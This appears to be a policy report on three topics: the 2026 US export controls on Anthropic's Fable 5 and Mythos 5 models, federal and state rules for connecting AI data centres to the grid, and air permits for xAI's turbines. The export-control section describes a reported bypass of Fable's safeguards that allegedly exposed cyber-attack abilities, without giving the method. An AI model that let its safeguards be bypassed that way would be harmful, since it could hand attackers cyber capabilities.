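Officials spent hours on Friday urging Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" but offered no details, an Anthropic source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic didn't comply, and the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Lutnick had restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.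 Fable was offline by about 10 p.m., while the company's other models stayed online.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the restriction. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases.

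On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic announced that Fable would return worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. These promises are broad, and it isn't publicly known what technical change, if any, persuaded him that the models had become safe to export.

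### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

The government argued that a trusted company had shown it a serious weakness and that Anthropic had refused to act. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer product on sale over safety. A White House official said the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA), according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). The officials on the calls then felt they had "proof". They described export controls as a last resort, used after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for more time and information without promising to withdraw the model.

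Anthropic responded that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. According to the statement, testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities, and the government had given only verbal evidence. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to bypasses, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

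The two sides were partly applying different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controls on models that add to what an adversary can already do from controls on any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence works only under the first, narrower test. The argument for the broader test is that a government can't take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. But the broader test would cover most frontier models, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict others with similar cyber abilities. It is hard to explain that choice under either test, unless officials knew something about Fable that they didn't publish.

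Outsiders can't settle how serious the weakness was. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, called the response wildly disproportionate, but she had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. The officials who called the weakness grave were defending their own decision. Fortune (2026) reported that some observers suspected retaliation because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, but that Sacks denied any connection.

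### Is using a model an export?

The legal case for controlling the model's weights was stronger than the case for restricting ordinary customers' use of the model. Export law covers goods, software and "technology", defined as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Weights fit that definition best, Rozenshtein argued, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when someone uses the model. A control on weights alone would have affected some foreign employees but not customers.

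A customer uses an AI model remotely by sending it a question over the internet and getting an answer back. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote use isn't an export. A company could let foreigners use software on a US server as long as they couldn't download it and didn't receive code or controlled technology, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

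Commerce's best answer may be that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies. Access would then start to look like a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of software that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of such laborious copying doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it's hard to see why distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

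Rozenshtein suggested another route, treating a model's answers as the controlled technology. Instructions that help someone build a tool for cyberattacks could count as information needed to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter named the models and didn't mention particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help build.

The worldwide scope is also hard to justify. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence services in a short list of countries, while Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person everywhere. Mayer Brown accepts there was public evidence of a risk from foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented. Commerce could argue that a narrower ban would be easy to evade, since a Chinese operative can pose as a Canadian customer, but Lutnick didn't make that argument in the letter.

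Another part of section 4817 requires public notice and consultation between agencies before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Lutnick had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

Congress was meanwhile considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, told the House that under existing law, "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). His statement counts against Lutnick's theory, but it isn't decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has. Another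 speaker said only that existing law did not "explicitly" cover remote access.

The bill was still waiting for a Senate vote on July 30, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Even if it passes, it may not settle the matter for AI models. The Senate version focuses on cloud infrastructure, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises that version's definition as too narrow. BIS's November rule on renting advanced chips abroad doesn't settle the matter either. Wiley reads it as narrowing the old opinions without overturning them, and the rule's new licence requirement for data centres applies to supplying the chips.

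BIS could have used a more open method that let every developer know where the limit was. Mayer Brown suggests that the agency could define the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary control in a category that the rules reserve for new technologies.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

One customer did sue over the letter. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5. On June 23 it asked the federal court in Washington, DC, to cancel the directive. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

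Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after access returned. Legion's lawyer confirmed the dismissal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (July 31, 2026). The case produced no ruling on whether access to a model is an export, so Commerce could use the same theory again.

The legal doubts were of little practical help to Anthropic. If the old BIS opinions were right, the company might have been able to keep serving customers legally. But relying on that reading of the rules would have meant risking criminal penalties, and even a quick court case could have lasted longer than the 18 days it took to negotiate a way out.

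### Who made the decision

Political appointees decided to restrict the models. Lutnick signed the letter, and the calls with Amodei included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. During one call Bessent told Amodei that he was making a "bad decision". *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that BIS officials helped draft the letter, but their help with drafting doesn't show that they proposed the restriction or had a chance to object.

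Jeffrey Kessler, the appointee who runs BIS, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the letter, according to S&P Global (2026), and that the law didn't require one for an is-informed letter. That may be right for section 744.22, but it doesn't answer the House members' question about section 4817.

Kessler denied that the government had acted on a phone call, and said it had relied on its own assessment of the risk of letting the model spread. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. In the testimony that S&P Global reported, he didn't say what CAISI had found or whether it had examined the reported bypass before Lutnick signed the letter.

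Other accounts differ somewhat from his. White House officials pointed to the NSA's check of Amazon's findings. Lutnick cited a BIS evaluation of the risks when he lifted the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. CAISI, the NSA and BIS may all have contributed at different times. But the letter came about a day after Jassy's reported warning, which left little time to test the claim thoroughly.

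In an August letter to three cabinet secretaries and three senior White House officials, five senators were still asking which agencies and officials judge a model's risk and how a company can appeal (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). Career specialists may have done more than the public record shows. Even so, the Commerce Department gives a shipment of chips to China a more formal review than it gave this decision, because three other departments can comment on the shipment.

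### The effect on other developers

The interruption was short. It lasted eighteen days, about a sixth of the time AI time horizons take to double at the rate assumed earlier. But the letter bound the developer directly and took a product off the market within hours, and the same official who imposed the restriction decided when to lift it. By contrast, the Biden administration's reporting duty for powerful models never required a company to withhold one.

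The letter also affected companies that did not receive it. On June 26, at officials' request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step. It agreed to the limit two weeks after a competitor lost its best models overnight, though it might have agreed anyway, since the executive order already encouraged early access for trusted partners.

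At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that developers had now seen that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its maker doesn't follow the process in the order.

The senators worried that such uncertainty would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the June 12 suspension. One share price is weak evidence that customers are switching, but foreign users learned that they could lose an American model overnight. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, predicts that the episode will strengthen efforts in Europe and elsewhere to build models outside US control.

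## Connecting data centres to the electricity grid

Connecting a data centre that trains frontier AI models to the electricity grid can take years. Most of the people who handle the request work for power companies, which follow rules that regulators write or approve.

In the United States, much of the argument concerns PJM Interconnection, the company that runs the high-voltage grid in all or part of 13 states, including the cluster of data centres in northern Virginia. In 2025 PJM forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 gigawatts of that growth, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

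### From request to power

A developer that wants 500 megawatts for a new site in PJM's area normally becomes a retail customer of the local utility, which obtains transmission service from PJM on the developer's behalf.

| Step | Who handles it in PJM's area | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Local utility | The developer gives the site, the size and the date it wants power |
| Deposit | Local utility | The developer pays towards the study |
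| Grid study | Local utility, with further studies by PJM | Engineers model whether the lines and substations can carry the load |
| Upgrades | Utility for local lines, PJM for regional ones | They plan new equipment; state and local officials rule on sites |
| Allocation of cost | FERC for transmission rates, state commission for retail rates | Regulators decide which customers pay |
| Connection | Local utility | It builds the last link and switches on the supply |

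PJM's tariff, the FERC-approved rules on its prices and terms, had no study procedure specifically for large loads, and each utility used its own. FERC worried that this caused disputes over timing and upgrades. It also worried that the arrangement encouraged speculative requests, since a developer planning one data centre can ask several utilities for power and see which answers first.

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in part of the central United States, had already written special rules, which FERC approved in January 2026. An applicant there pays a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 study deposit, plus $200,000 if engineers need a detailed simulation of fast electrical disturbances. The local utility can ask for another $25,000. The total is at most $335,000, or 67 cents per kilowatt for a 500-megawatt site. FERC expected the deposits to discourage speculation, but a company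 planning to spend billions could easily pay them in several places at once.

SPP also requires equipment that can disconnect the site remotely, and it normally limits increases and decreases in demand to 20 megawatts a minute. At that rate, a 500-megawatt site would need 25 minutes to go from zero to full power.

Who pays for upgrades in PJM depends on how the request is made. A customer who applies for new transmission service must pay the full cost of upgrades that PJM wouldn't otherwise have needed. But a data centre is often treated as growth in an existing utility's demand. The utility then plans the local upgrades itself, PJM checks only that they don't harm the wider grid, and customers across the utility's zone pay the cost. For the largest regional lines, PJM divides half the cost among zones by their share of demand and half by how much each zone uses the new line.

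Other customers can therefore end up paying for a data centre's power lines. Buckeye, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in demand in Virginia, mostly from data centres, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. At that rate, a 500-megawatt site would account for about $600 million.

### Why federal authority is disputed

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, but leaves retail sales, power plants and local distribution to the states. A power plant on the high-voltage grid usually sells wholesale, and FERC has set standard terms for connecting such plants since 2003. A data centre at the same substation is a retail customer because it buys power for its own use, and FERC had historically declined to regulate such connections.

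Supporters of federal authority argue that connecting any customer to the grid is part of transmission service. FERC already regulates connections for wholesale buyers, and in 2002 the Supreme Court upheld its authority over transmission sold to retail customers separately from the power. A very large site can also raise costs and cause faults in neighbouring states. Opponents argue that whoever controls the connection controls whether a customer gets retail service, a decision Congress left to the states.

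Energy Secretary Chris Wright took the federal side on October 23, 2025, when he sent FERC a proposal for one national rule covering loads of 20 megawatts or more. The rule would set standard deposits and penalties for withdrawing, and would make these customers pay the full cost of upgrades. The law lets an energy secretary propose a rule to FERC, but the commissioners decide whether to adopt it. Wright asked them to finish by April 30, 2026.

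The proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to the law firm Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. PJM (2025) warned that a central process would bring costs and delays that were "likely to frustrate" the goal of speed, and wanted utilities to stay involved because they own and know the equipment. On April 16 FERC announced that it agreed reform was urgent and intended to act, but it did not issue a rule by the end of April.

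### Data centres beside power plants

A developer can try to shorten the wait by building next to a power plant and taking electricity directly from it. In November 2024 FERC voted two to one against a plan to let an Amazon data centre take up to 480 megawatts directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, instead of 300. Critics had objected that such a site still relies on the grid when the plant stops but may not pay its share of the grid's costs. In June 2025 Amazon and Talen, the plant's main owner, announced a new deal for up to 1,920 megawatts, four times the limit in the rejected plan, with the power going through the grid. FERC's refusal changed how Amazon would get the electricity and what it would pay for, but did not stop it from contracting for more.

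FERC had meanwhile opened a wider case on PJM's rules in February 2025. In FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding* (2025), issued that December, the commissioners found the rules for these sites unreasonable because they were unclear, and told PJM to offer three kinds of service:

- Network service covers the site's full demand, with an interruptible version until the upgrades are finished.
- Firm contract demand lets the site reserve a fixed amount, such as 100 of its 500 megawatts, and rely on the plant next door for the rest.
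- Non-firm contract demand lets the site draw from the grid only when there is room.

A site that promises to use less of the grid should need fewer upgrades and could start sooner. But in June 2026, sixteen months after opening the case, FERC accepted only part of PJM's draft, rejected part and gave the company 60 more days to revise it. Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues (2026), in *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation*, point out that none of the services was yet fully final.

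### Six orders in place of a rule

On June 18, 2026, FERC answered Wright's proposal with six show-cause orders, one for each regional grid operator it regulates. FERC preliminarily found that each operator's tariff appeared unreasonable because it didn't deal properly with large loads. The orders required each operator to defend its tariff or explain what would fix it. If FERC confirms its finding, it can impose a replacement tariff.

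The operators could also propose their own changes under a different section of the Act, which gives them more say over the design, and FERC strongly encouraged them to do so. Utility Dive's Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act.

| Deadline | Date in 2026 | What was due |
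|---|---|---|
| 30 days | July 20 | A report on how the operator will ensure enough generation for large loads |
| 45 days | August 3 | Any request to pause the case, for up to 90 days |
| 60 days | August 17 | A defence of the tariff, or proposed changes |

The orders asserted much less federal power than Wright had wanted. FERC claimed authority over how operators and utilities study transmission service for large loads, because those studies determine which upgrades go into federal transmission rates. It left retail terms and data centre siting to the states, and declined to settle the rest of the question of jurisdiction. In the PJM order, it suggested defining a large load as 50 megawatts or more, rather than 20, and studying each request within 60 to 90 days. It also told operators to avoid disrupting deals that developers had already signed or nearly finished.

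FERC's chair, Laura Swett, defended the separate orders as more legally durable than one rule for every region. This is plausible because a court could strike down a national rule in one case, and the regions had started from different points. But the choice delayed any binding change. Wright had asked for a finished rule by April, and in June FERC had only begun to ask operators for their own rules. FERC kept Wright's proposal open in case the regional approach fails.

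### What the operators proposed

On July 28, PJM and its utilities asked for a 90-day pause, according to FERC (2026). New England's operator, ISO-NE, also asked for 90 days and promised a proposal by November 16, the first working day after such a pause would end. Five operators had submitted reforms by November 19, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026).

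PJM's Fast Energization plan would study new power plants and large loads together and cut the projected interconnection time from two years to one. Developers would have to commit money and prove their readiness earlier in the process. The plan would also show states which transmission costs come from data centres, so that states can bill those customers (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). Other grid operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own generation, and clearer costs (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

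A year is still about four times the 90-day limit that FERC suggested for studying a load, although PJM's year covers power plants too. At the doubling time assumed earlier, AI time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the combined queue would slow down both new generation and customers' connections. Miller works for an association of corporate energy buyers, whose members want to connect quickly, but the concern is reasonable, because when one study covers hundreds of projects, a dispute about a power plant can hold up a data centre that doesn't depend on it. PJM responds that separate studies duplicate work.

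PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by March 16, 2027, so developers were still using the old process in early December.

By then FERC had ruled on a separate PJM plan for generation shortages, under which PJM would curtail new large loads that came without matching new power plants. On October 9 FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry to track such customers, according to Troutman Energy Report, but rejected almost everything else. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC found the curtailment plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory.

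FERC had also rejected a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, which wanted PJM to connect large data centres only when it could serve them reliably. RTO Insider reports that FERC was already considering those issues in other cases. Together, the decisions left PJM without clear authority to turn a data centre away on the grounds that the region is short of power.

Elected and appointed leaders were pressing PJM at the same time. In January the governors of all 13 states and a White House energy council called on it to buy new generating capacity and charge the cost to suppliers of data centres that hadn't arranged their own supply. In October the Energy Department urged PJM, in a filing at FERC, to track delayed and cancelled projects so that the right customers pay. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) called the filing rare. But FERC's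 commissioners changed the size threshold, legal basis and form of the administration's design for large loads.

### Ohio's minimum bill

State commissions can make developers pay for requesting more capacity than they need, because the commissions approve what utilities charge retail customers. In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission approved a special tariff for new data centres above 25 megawatts in AEP Ohio's service area, which includes Columbus. These data centres have to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they book, even if they use less. The commitment lasts 12 years, including up to four years for the site to reach full demand. A developer also has to prove it can pay, and owes an exit fee if it cancels the project.

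Take a site that has finished building up, has booked 500 megawatts and uses only 250. The utility bills it for 425. If the charge for the wires is $10 per kilowatt a month (a round figure for illustration, which leaves out the electricity itself), the bill works out like this:

| Basis | Capacity billed | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual use | 250 MW | $2.5 million | $30 million |
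| Minimum payment | 425 MW | $4.25 million | $51 million |
| Extra cost of unused capacity | 175 MW | $1.75 million | $21 million |

Over the eight years after the build-up, the unused capacity would cost $168 million. An exit fee equal to three years of minimum payments would come to $153 million.

These are large sums for a speculator who has an option on a field and hopes to sell the site, but they matter much less to a frontier developer. If the finished data centre costs $20 billion including chips, the extra $21 million a year is about 0.1% of that cost.

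The tariff greatly reduced requests. AEP Ohio had stopped signing new data centre agreements in central Ohio in March 2023 because it had more requests than its lines could serve. When it reopened the process under the new terms, the total fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the dropped requests were probably duplicates or projects unlikely to be built, so developers probably abandoned less than 17 gigawatts of real construction. The pause may have mattered more to serious developers, because they couldn't get a new agreement there at any price for more than two years.

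### Ireland's connection rule

Ireland went further than Ohio, because its grid operator largely stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin, where developers most wanted to build. In November 2021 the Irish energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid companies to judge data centre applications by whether the area had spare capacity, whether the site could generate its own power on demand, and whether it could reduce its use when asked. EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, then indicated that it didn't expect to connect new data centres around Dublin until 2028.

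The limit affected even the largest companies. In August 2024 South Dublin County Council refused Google permission for another data centre. Its reasons included the shortage of grid capacity that the grid operator had identified.

Even so, data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity use rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, as companies kept filling the capacity they had already contracted. The rule stopped new projects long before it could slow total consumption, and it gave an advantage to companies that had signed early.

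In December 2025 the regulator reopened grid connections to new data centres, which must provide generation or storage to match their demand, on site or nearby, and eventually meet 80% of their annual use from new Irish renewable projects. Ireland is good evidence that a connection rule can decide whether a data centre gets built in a particular country, but weaker evidence about the worldwide total, because companies turned away from Dublin could build elsewhere.

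### Generating power on site

A developer that can't wait for grid power can also make its own electricity. While waiting for more grid power, Elon Musk's xAI began training at its first Memphis site in 2024 largely on gas turbines, which needed air permits. A site with no grid connection avoids the queue and most of FERC's authority, but it has to buy spare generators for breakdowns and find enough gas.

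Most developers want both their own power plant and a grid connection, and regulators have more control over that arrangement. SPP offers a faster study for a power plant that serves only one large load and is no more than two substations away from it. For a long time, utilities in PJM could use on-site generation to reduce their transmission charges without limit. According to National Law Review, FERC has accepted a 50-megawatt threshold for this, excluding backup power, so on-site generation no longer removes most of the transmission charges at a 500-megawatt site.

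Many data centres already have large backup plants, and switching to them suddenly can disturb the grid. On July 22, 2026, data centres in PJM's area moved nearly 3.9 gigawatts of demand, equivalent to almost eight 500-megawatt sites, to on-site generators after a routine grid disturbance. The switch affected voltages and frequency across the eastern United States. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) describes proposed rules that would require data centres to stay connected through such disturbances. Developers that keep a grid connection would have to design their equipment to comply.

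### Do regulators change how much gets built?

The decisions in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Ireland changed where developers could build, how they got power and what they paid. It is much harder to establish whether such decisions reduce the total amount of AI computing, partly because nobody knows how much of the demand is real. Commonwealth Edison, the utility for Chicago, raised its forecast of extra demand from large loads by 6 gigawatts in a single year, to 11 gigawatts by 2040. PJM at first planned to buy 6,800 megawatts of emergency generating capacity, but that target could fall to 630 megawatts after its utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. This 91% drop would be weak evidence of how many data centres developers gave up.

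The effect of slow grid connections probably depends on whether developers are more limited by chips or by electricity. If chips are the tighter limit, a slow utility mainly leads developers to build in another state, because the same chips can run anywhere with power. If electricity is the tighter limit everywhere, each month in the queue leaves chips idle and reduces the computing available for training. On-site generation reduces this loss but does not eliminate it, because turbines also take time to order and install.

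As of December 2026, FERC had little leverage over frontier developers. Its June orders applied to grid operators and utilities, protected existing deals and hadn't yet produced a new study process in PJM. Local utilities had more leverage, because a developer can't draw power from their lines without a signed agreement, even if the federal government wants it connected quickly.

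## Air permits, zoning and environmental review

A developer that runs its own gas turbines can avoid the wait for a grid connection, but it has to deal with an air-quality office. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The developer also needs a water supply and permission to use the land. In the United States, most of these permissions come from city, county or state offices, and each one covers a single site.

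### Land, water and federal review

Local zoning rules list what an owner can build on each piece of land. If they allow a data centre, career planning staff check the drawings and the developer can start building. Otherwise the developer has to ask for a rezoning or a special permit. Staff write a recommendation, a planning commission usually holds a hearing, and in most places an elected council or county board votes. A council can also adopt a moratorium, which stops new applications for a fixed period, often while it writes stricter rules.

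Many data centres cool their chips by evaporating water, so their developers need an agreement with the local water utility. They also need a stormwater permit for construction, and another permit if they will discharge used cooling water into a river.

Federal environmental review applies less often than air permitting or zoning. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major decisions, such as leasing public land or lending money. A private data centre on private land often needs no such decision, and Congress exempted actions under the Clean Air Act from this review in 1974. Review matters more on federal land, such as the four Energy Department sites that the Trump administration offered for AI data centres in July 2025. That month President Trump also ordered agencies to shorten reviews for data centres that add more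 than 100 megawatts of demand.

### How an air permit works

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national air standards, but states and some counties issue most permits under EPA-approved plans. The developer first estimates the site's "potential to emit", meaning the pollution it would produce if all its equipment ran at full power for the 8,760 hours of the year. A binding limit on hours or fuel lowers this estimate.

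The permit office then compares the estimate with the threshold for a "major source". In an area that officially meets federal air standards, the threshold for a site like xAI's is 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as NOx, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed against xAI. For toxic pollutants, the threshold is 10 tons a year of any one pollutant or 25 tons a year of all of them combined.

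A major source has to show through computer modelling that it won't push the area's air over federal limits. It also has to use the "best available control technology", which means meeting the strictest emission limit that officials consider achievable at that site after weighing the cost. The office publishes a draft permit, takes comments and makes a decision, which opponents can appeal. The permit for xAI's permanent power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, went through these steps:

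| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Review begins | About August 2025 |
| Draft permit published | January 16, 2026 |
| Public hearing; comments close | February 17, 2026 |
| Permit board approves 41 turbines | March 10, 2026 |
| Board hears the appeal and upholds the permit | November 9–10, 2026 |

A company normally can't begin building a major source of air pollution until it has an air permit. In September 2025 the EPA announced that it would let companies start earlier on the parts of a site that don't emit pollution.

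### Getting under 250 tons

The way an office classifies equipment can matter more than what comes out of the exhaust. The NAACP estimated that 27 turbines xAI had installed in Southaven without a permit could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year. Here is how that figure changes under three treatments:

| Treatment of the 27 turbines | NOx counted per year | Major source for NOx? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, with no limit on hours | 1,700 tons | Yes |
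| Permanent, with a cap of 1,200 hours each | 233 tons | No |
| Temporary and exempt | 0 tons | No |

Capping the turbines at 1,200 hours a year cuts their maximum annual emissions from 1,700 tons to about 233 (1,700 × 1,200 / 8,760). But 1,200 hours is only 50 days, so the cap is no use to a developer that needs power all year. The exemption lets the turbines run all year and emit up to 1,700 tons that nobody counts.

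Caps suit backup generators, which seldom run. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reported in November that Mississippi was considering a permit for 50 diesel generators at another company's data centre in Rankin County. If each emitted 40 pounds of NOx an hour (a round figure for illustration), all 50 running constantly would emit 8,760 tons a year. The draft permit allows each engine 100 hours a year for maintenance, which would produce 100 tons in total at that rate. But it sets no limit on emergency use and doesn't clearly define an emergency.

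### Memphis: 15 permitted turbines

xAI ran turbines at its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, for about a year before it had an air permit. Lawyers for the NAACP counted at least 35, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, had accepted that turbines didn't need one if they stayed for less than a year.

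On July 2, 2025, the department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines with a combined output of 247 megawatts. The permit allowed 87 tons of NOx a year and 9.8 tons of formaldehyde, just under the 10-ton threshold for a single toxic pollutant. Community groups appealed to the local air pollution board that month. The permit was due to expire on January 2, 2027, after which xAI would need a new approval to keep running the turbines.

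### Southaven: 69 turbines without a permit

For its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line and less than ten miles from the first site. Its subsidiary MZX Tech bought the land in July 2025. On July 25 an xAI executive emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the plan, and four days later Jaricus Whitlock, an official in its air division, replied that the plant's turbines didn't need a permit. As long as they stayed on their trailers and left within 12 months, they counted as "mobile sources", which Mississippi exempts. The first three arrived on August 1.

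The fleet then grew quickly.

| Date | Turbines on site or still allowed | Approximate output |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | 400 MW |
| January 2026 | 27 | 495 MW |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 1,700 MW |
| End of August 2026 | 58 | 1,430 MW |

The department hadn't limited the number of temporary turbines. In May, when xAI had 46, the department told Mississippi Today that the company didn't have to notify it before adding more (*State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, 2026). Forty-two of the final 69 arrived after the state approved the permanent plant in March. By July the temporary turbines could produce about 40% more power than the permanent ones will.

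The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) finally limited xAI's temporary turbines on July 30. xAI can't add turbines that arrive after July 15, 2026, and must retire each of its existing ones by a fixed date, the last by July 14, 2027. It must also report on the shutdowns every two weeks. A turbine that breaks the conditions loses its exemption. In return, the state agreed that xAI had not violated Mississippi's permit rules.

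The order also let 13 turbines stay beyond the 12 months that had justified the exemption, three of them by five months. xAI had asked for more time because supply problems were delaying some of the permanent turbines. The state pointed out that these 13 had catalytic equipment to remove NOx and could meet the permanent plant's emission limits. This is a reasonable argument for choosing these turbines, but it applies to only 14 of the 69, which had about 11% of the total output. The others controlled NOx by injecting water, and most of them could stay until 2027.

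xAI shut down the first 11 turbines by the end of August, as SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026) reported. The schedule still allowed the other 58 to run in early December.

### The permanent plant

Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved the 41 permanent turbines (Stribling, 2026, *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*), which will generate 1.2 gigawatts. A week before the vote, SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell told President Trump at the White House that her company, which had bought xAI in February, would supply that power itself, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. There is no public evidence that the White House influenced the state board.

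The permit affected how much the plant can pollute. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* cites xAI's estimate of more than 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants a year, or about 1.1 tons per megawatt. The NAACP's figures for the first 27 temporary turbines come to about 5 tons per megawatt. The two estimates come from opposing sides and may not cover the same pollutants, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the permitted plant will pollute much less per megawatt.

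The NAACP appealed the permit, arguing that the Memphis area was failing federal smog standards, so state rules required xAI to pay for "offsets" (cuts in pollution from other nearby sources). The board upheld its decision after a two-day hearing in November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

### Are turbines on trailers mobile?

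The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce it. It asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits, and in May requested an emergency order while the case continued. It mainly argues that a mobile source is something such as a car or a train, which pollutes while it moves. Federal emission standards treat a turbine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even if it sits on a vehicle. Each of xAI's turbines weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two articulated lorries, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the plaintiffs' case.

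xAI argued that the turbines were temporary and mobile, as Mississippi had agreed. A company that asks the regulator and gets a written answer has some reason to rely on it, and that is xAI's best argument on fairness. But it doesn't settle what the law requires, because Mississippi's air plan is also enforceable in federal court.

The EPA's actions have supported both sides of the dispute. In January 2026 it completed new emission standards for turbines, including temporary ones, with easier limits for those that stay at a site for up to two years. It did not accept that a turbine is exempt from air permits just because it is portable, which supported the residents' reading. But in June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the residents' case, and in July the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, joined that effort (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's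 xAI*).

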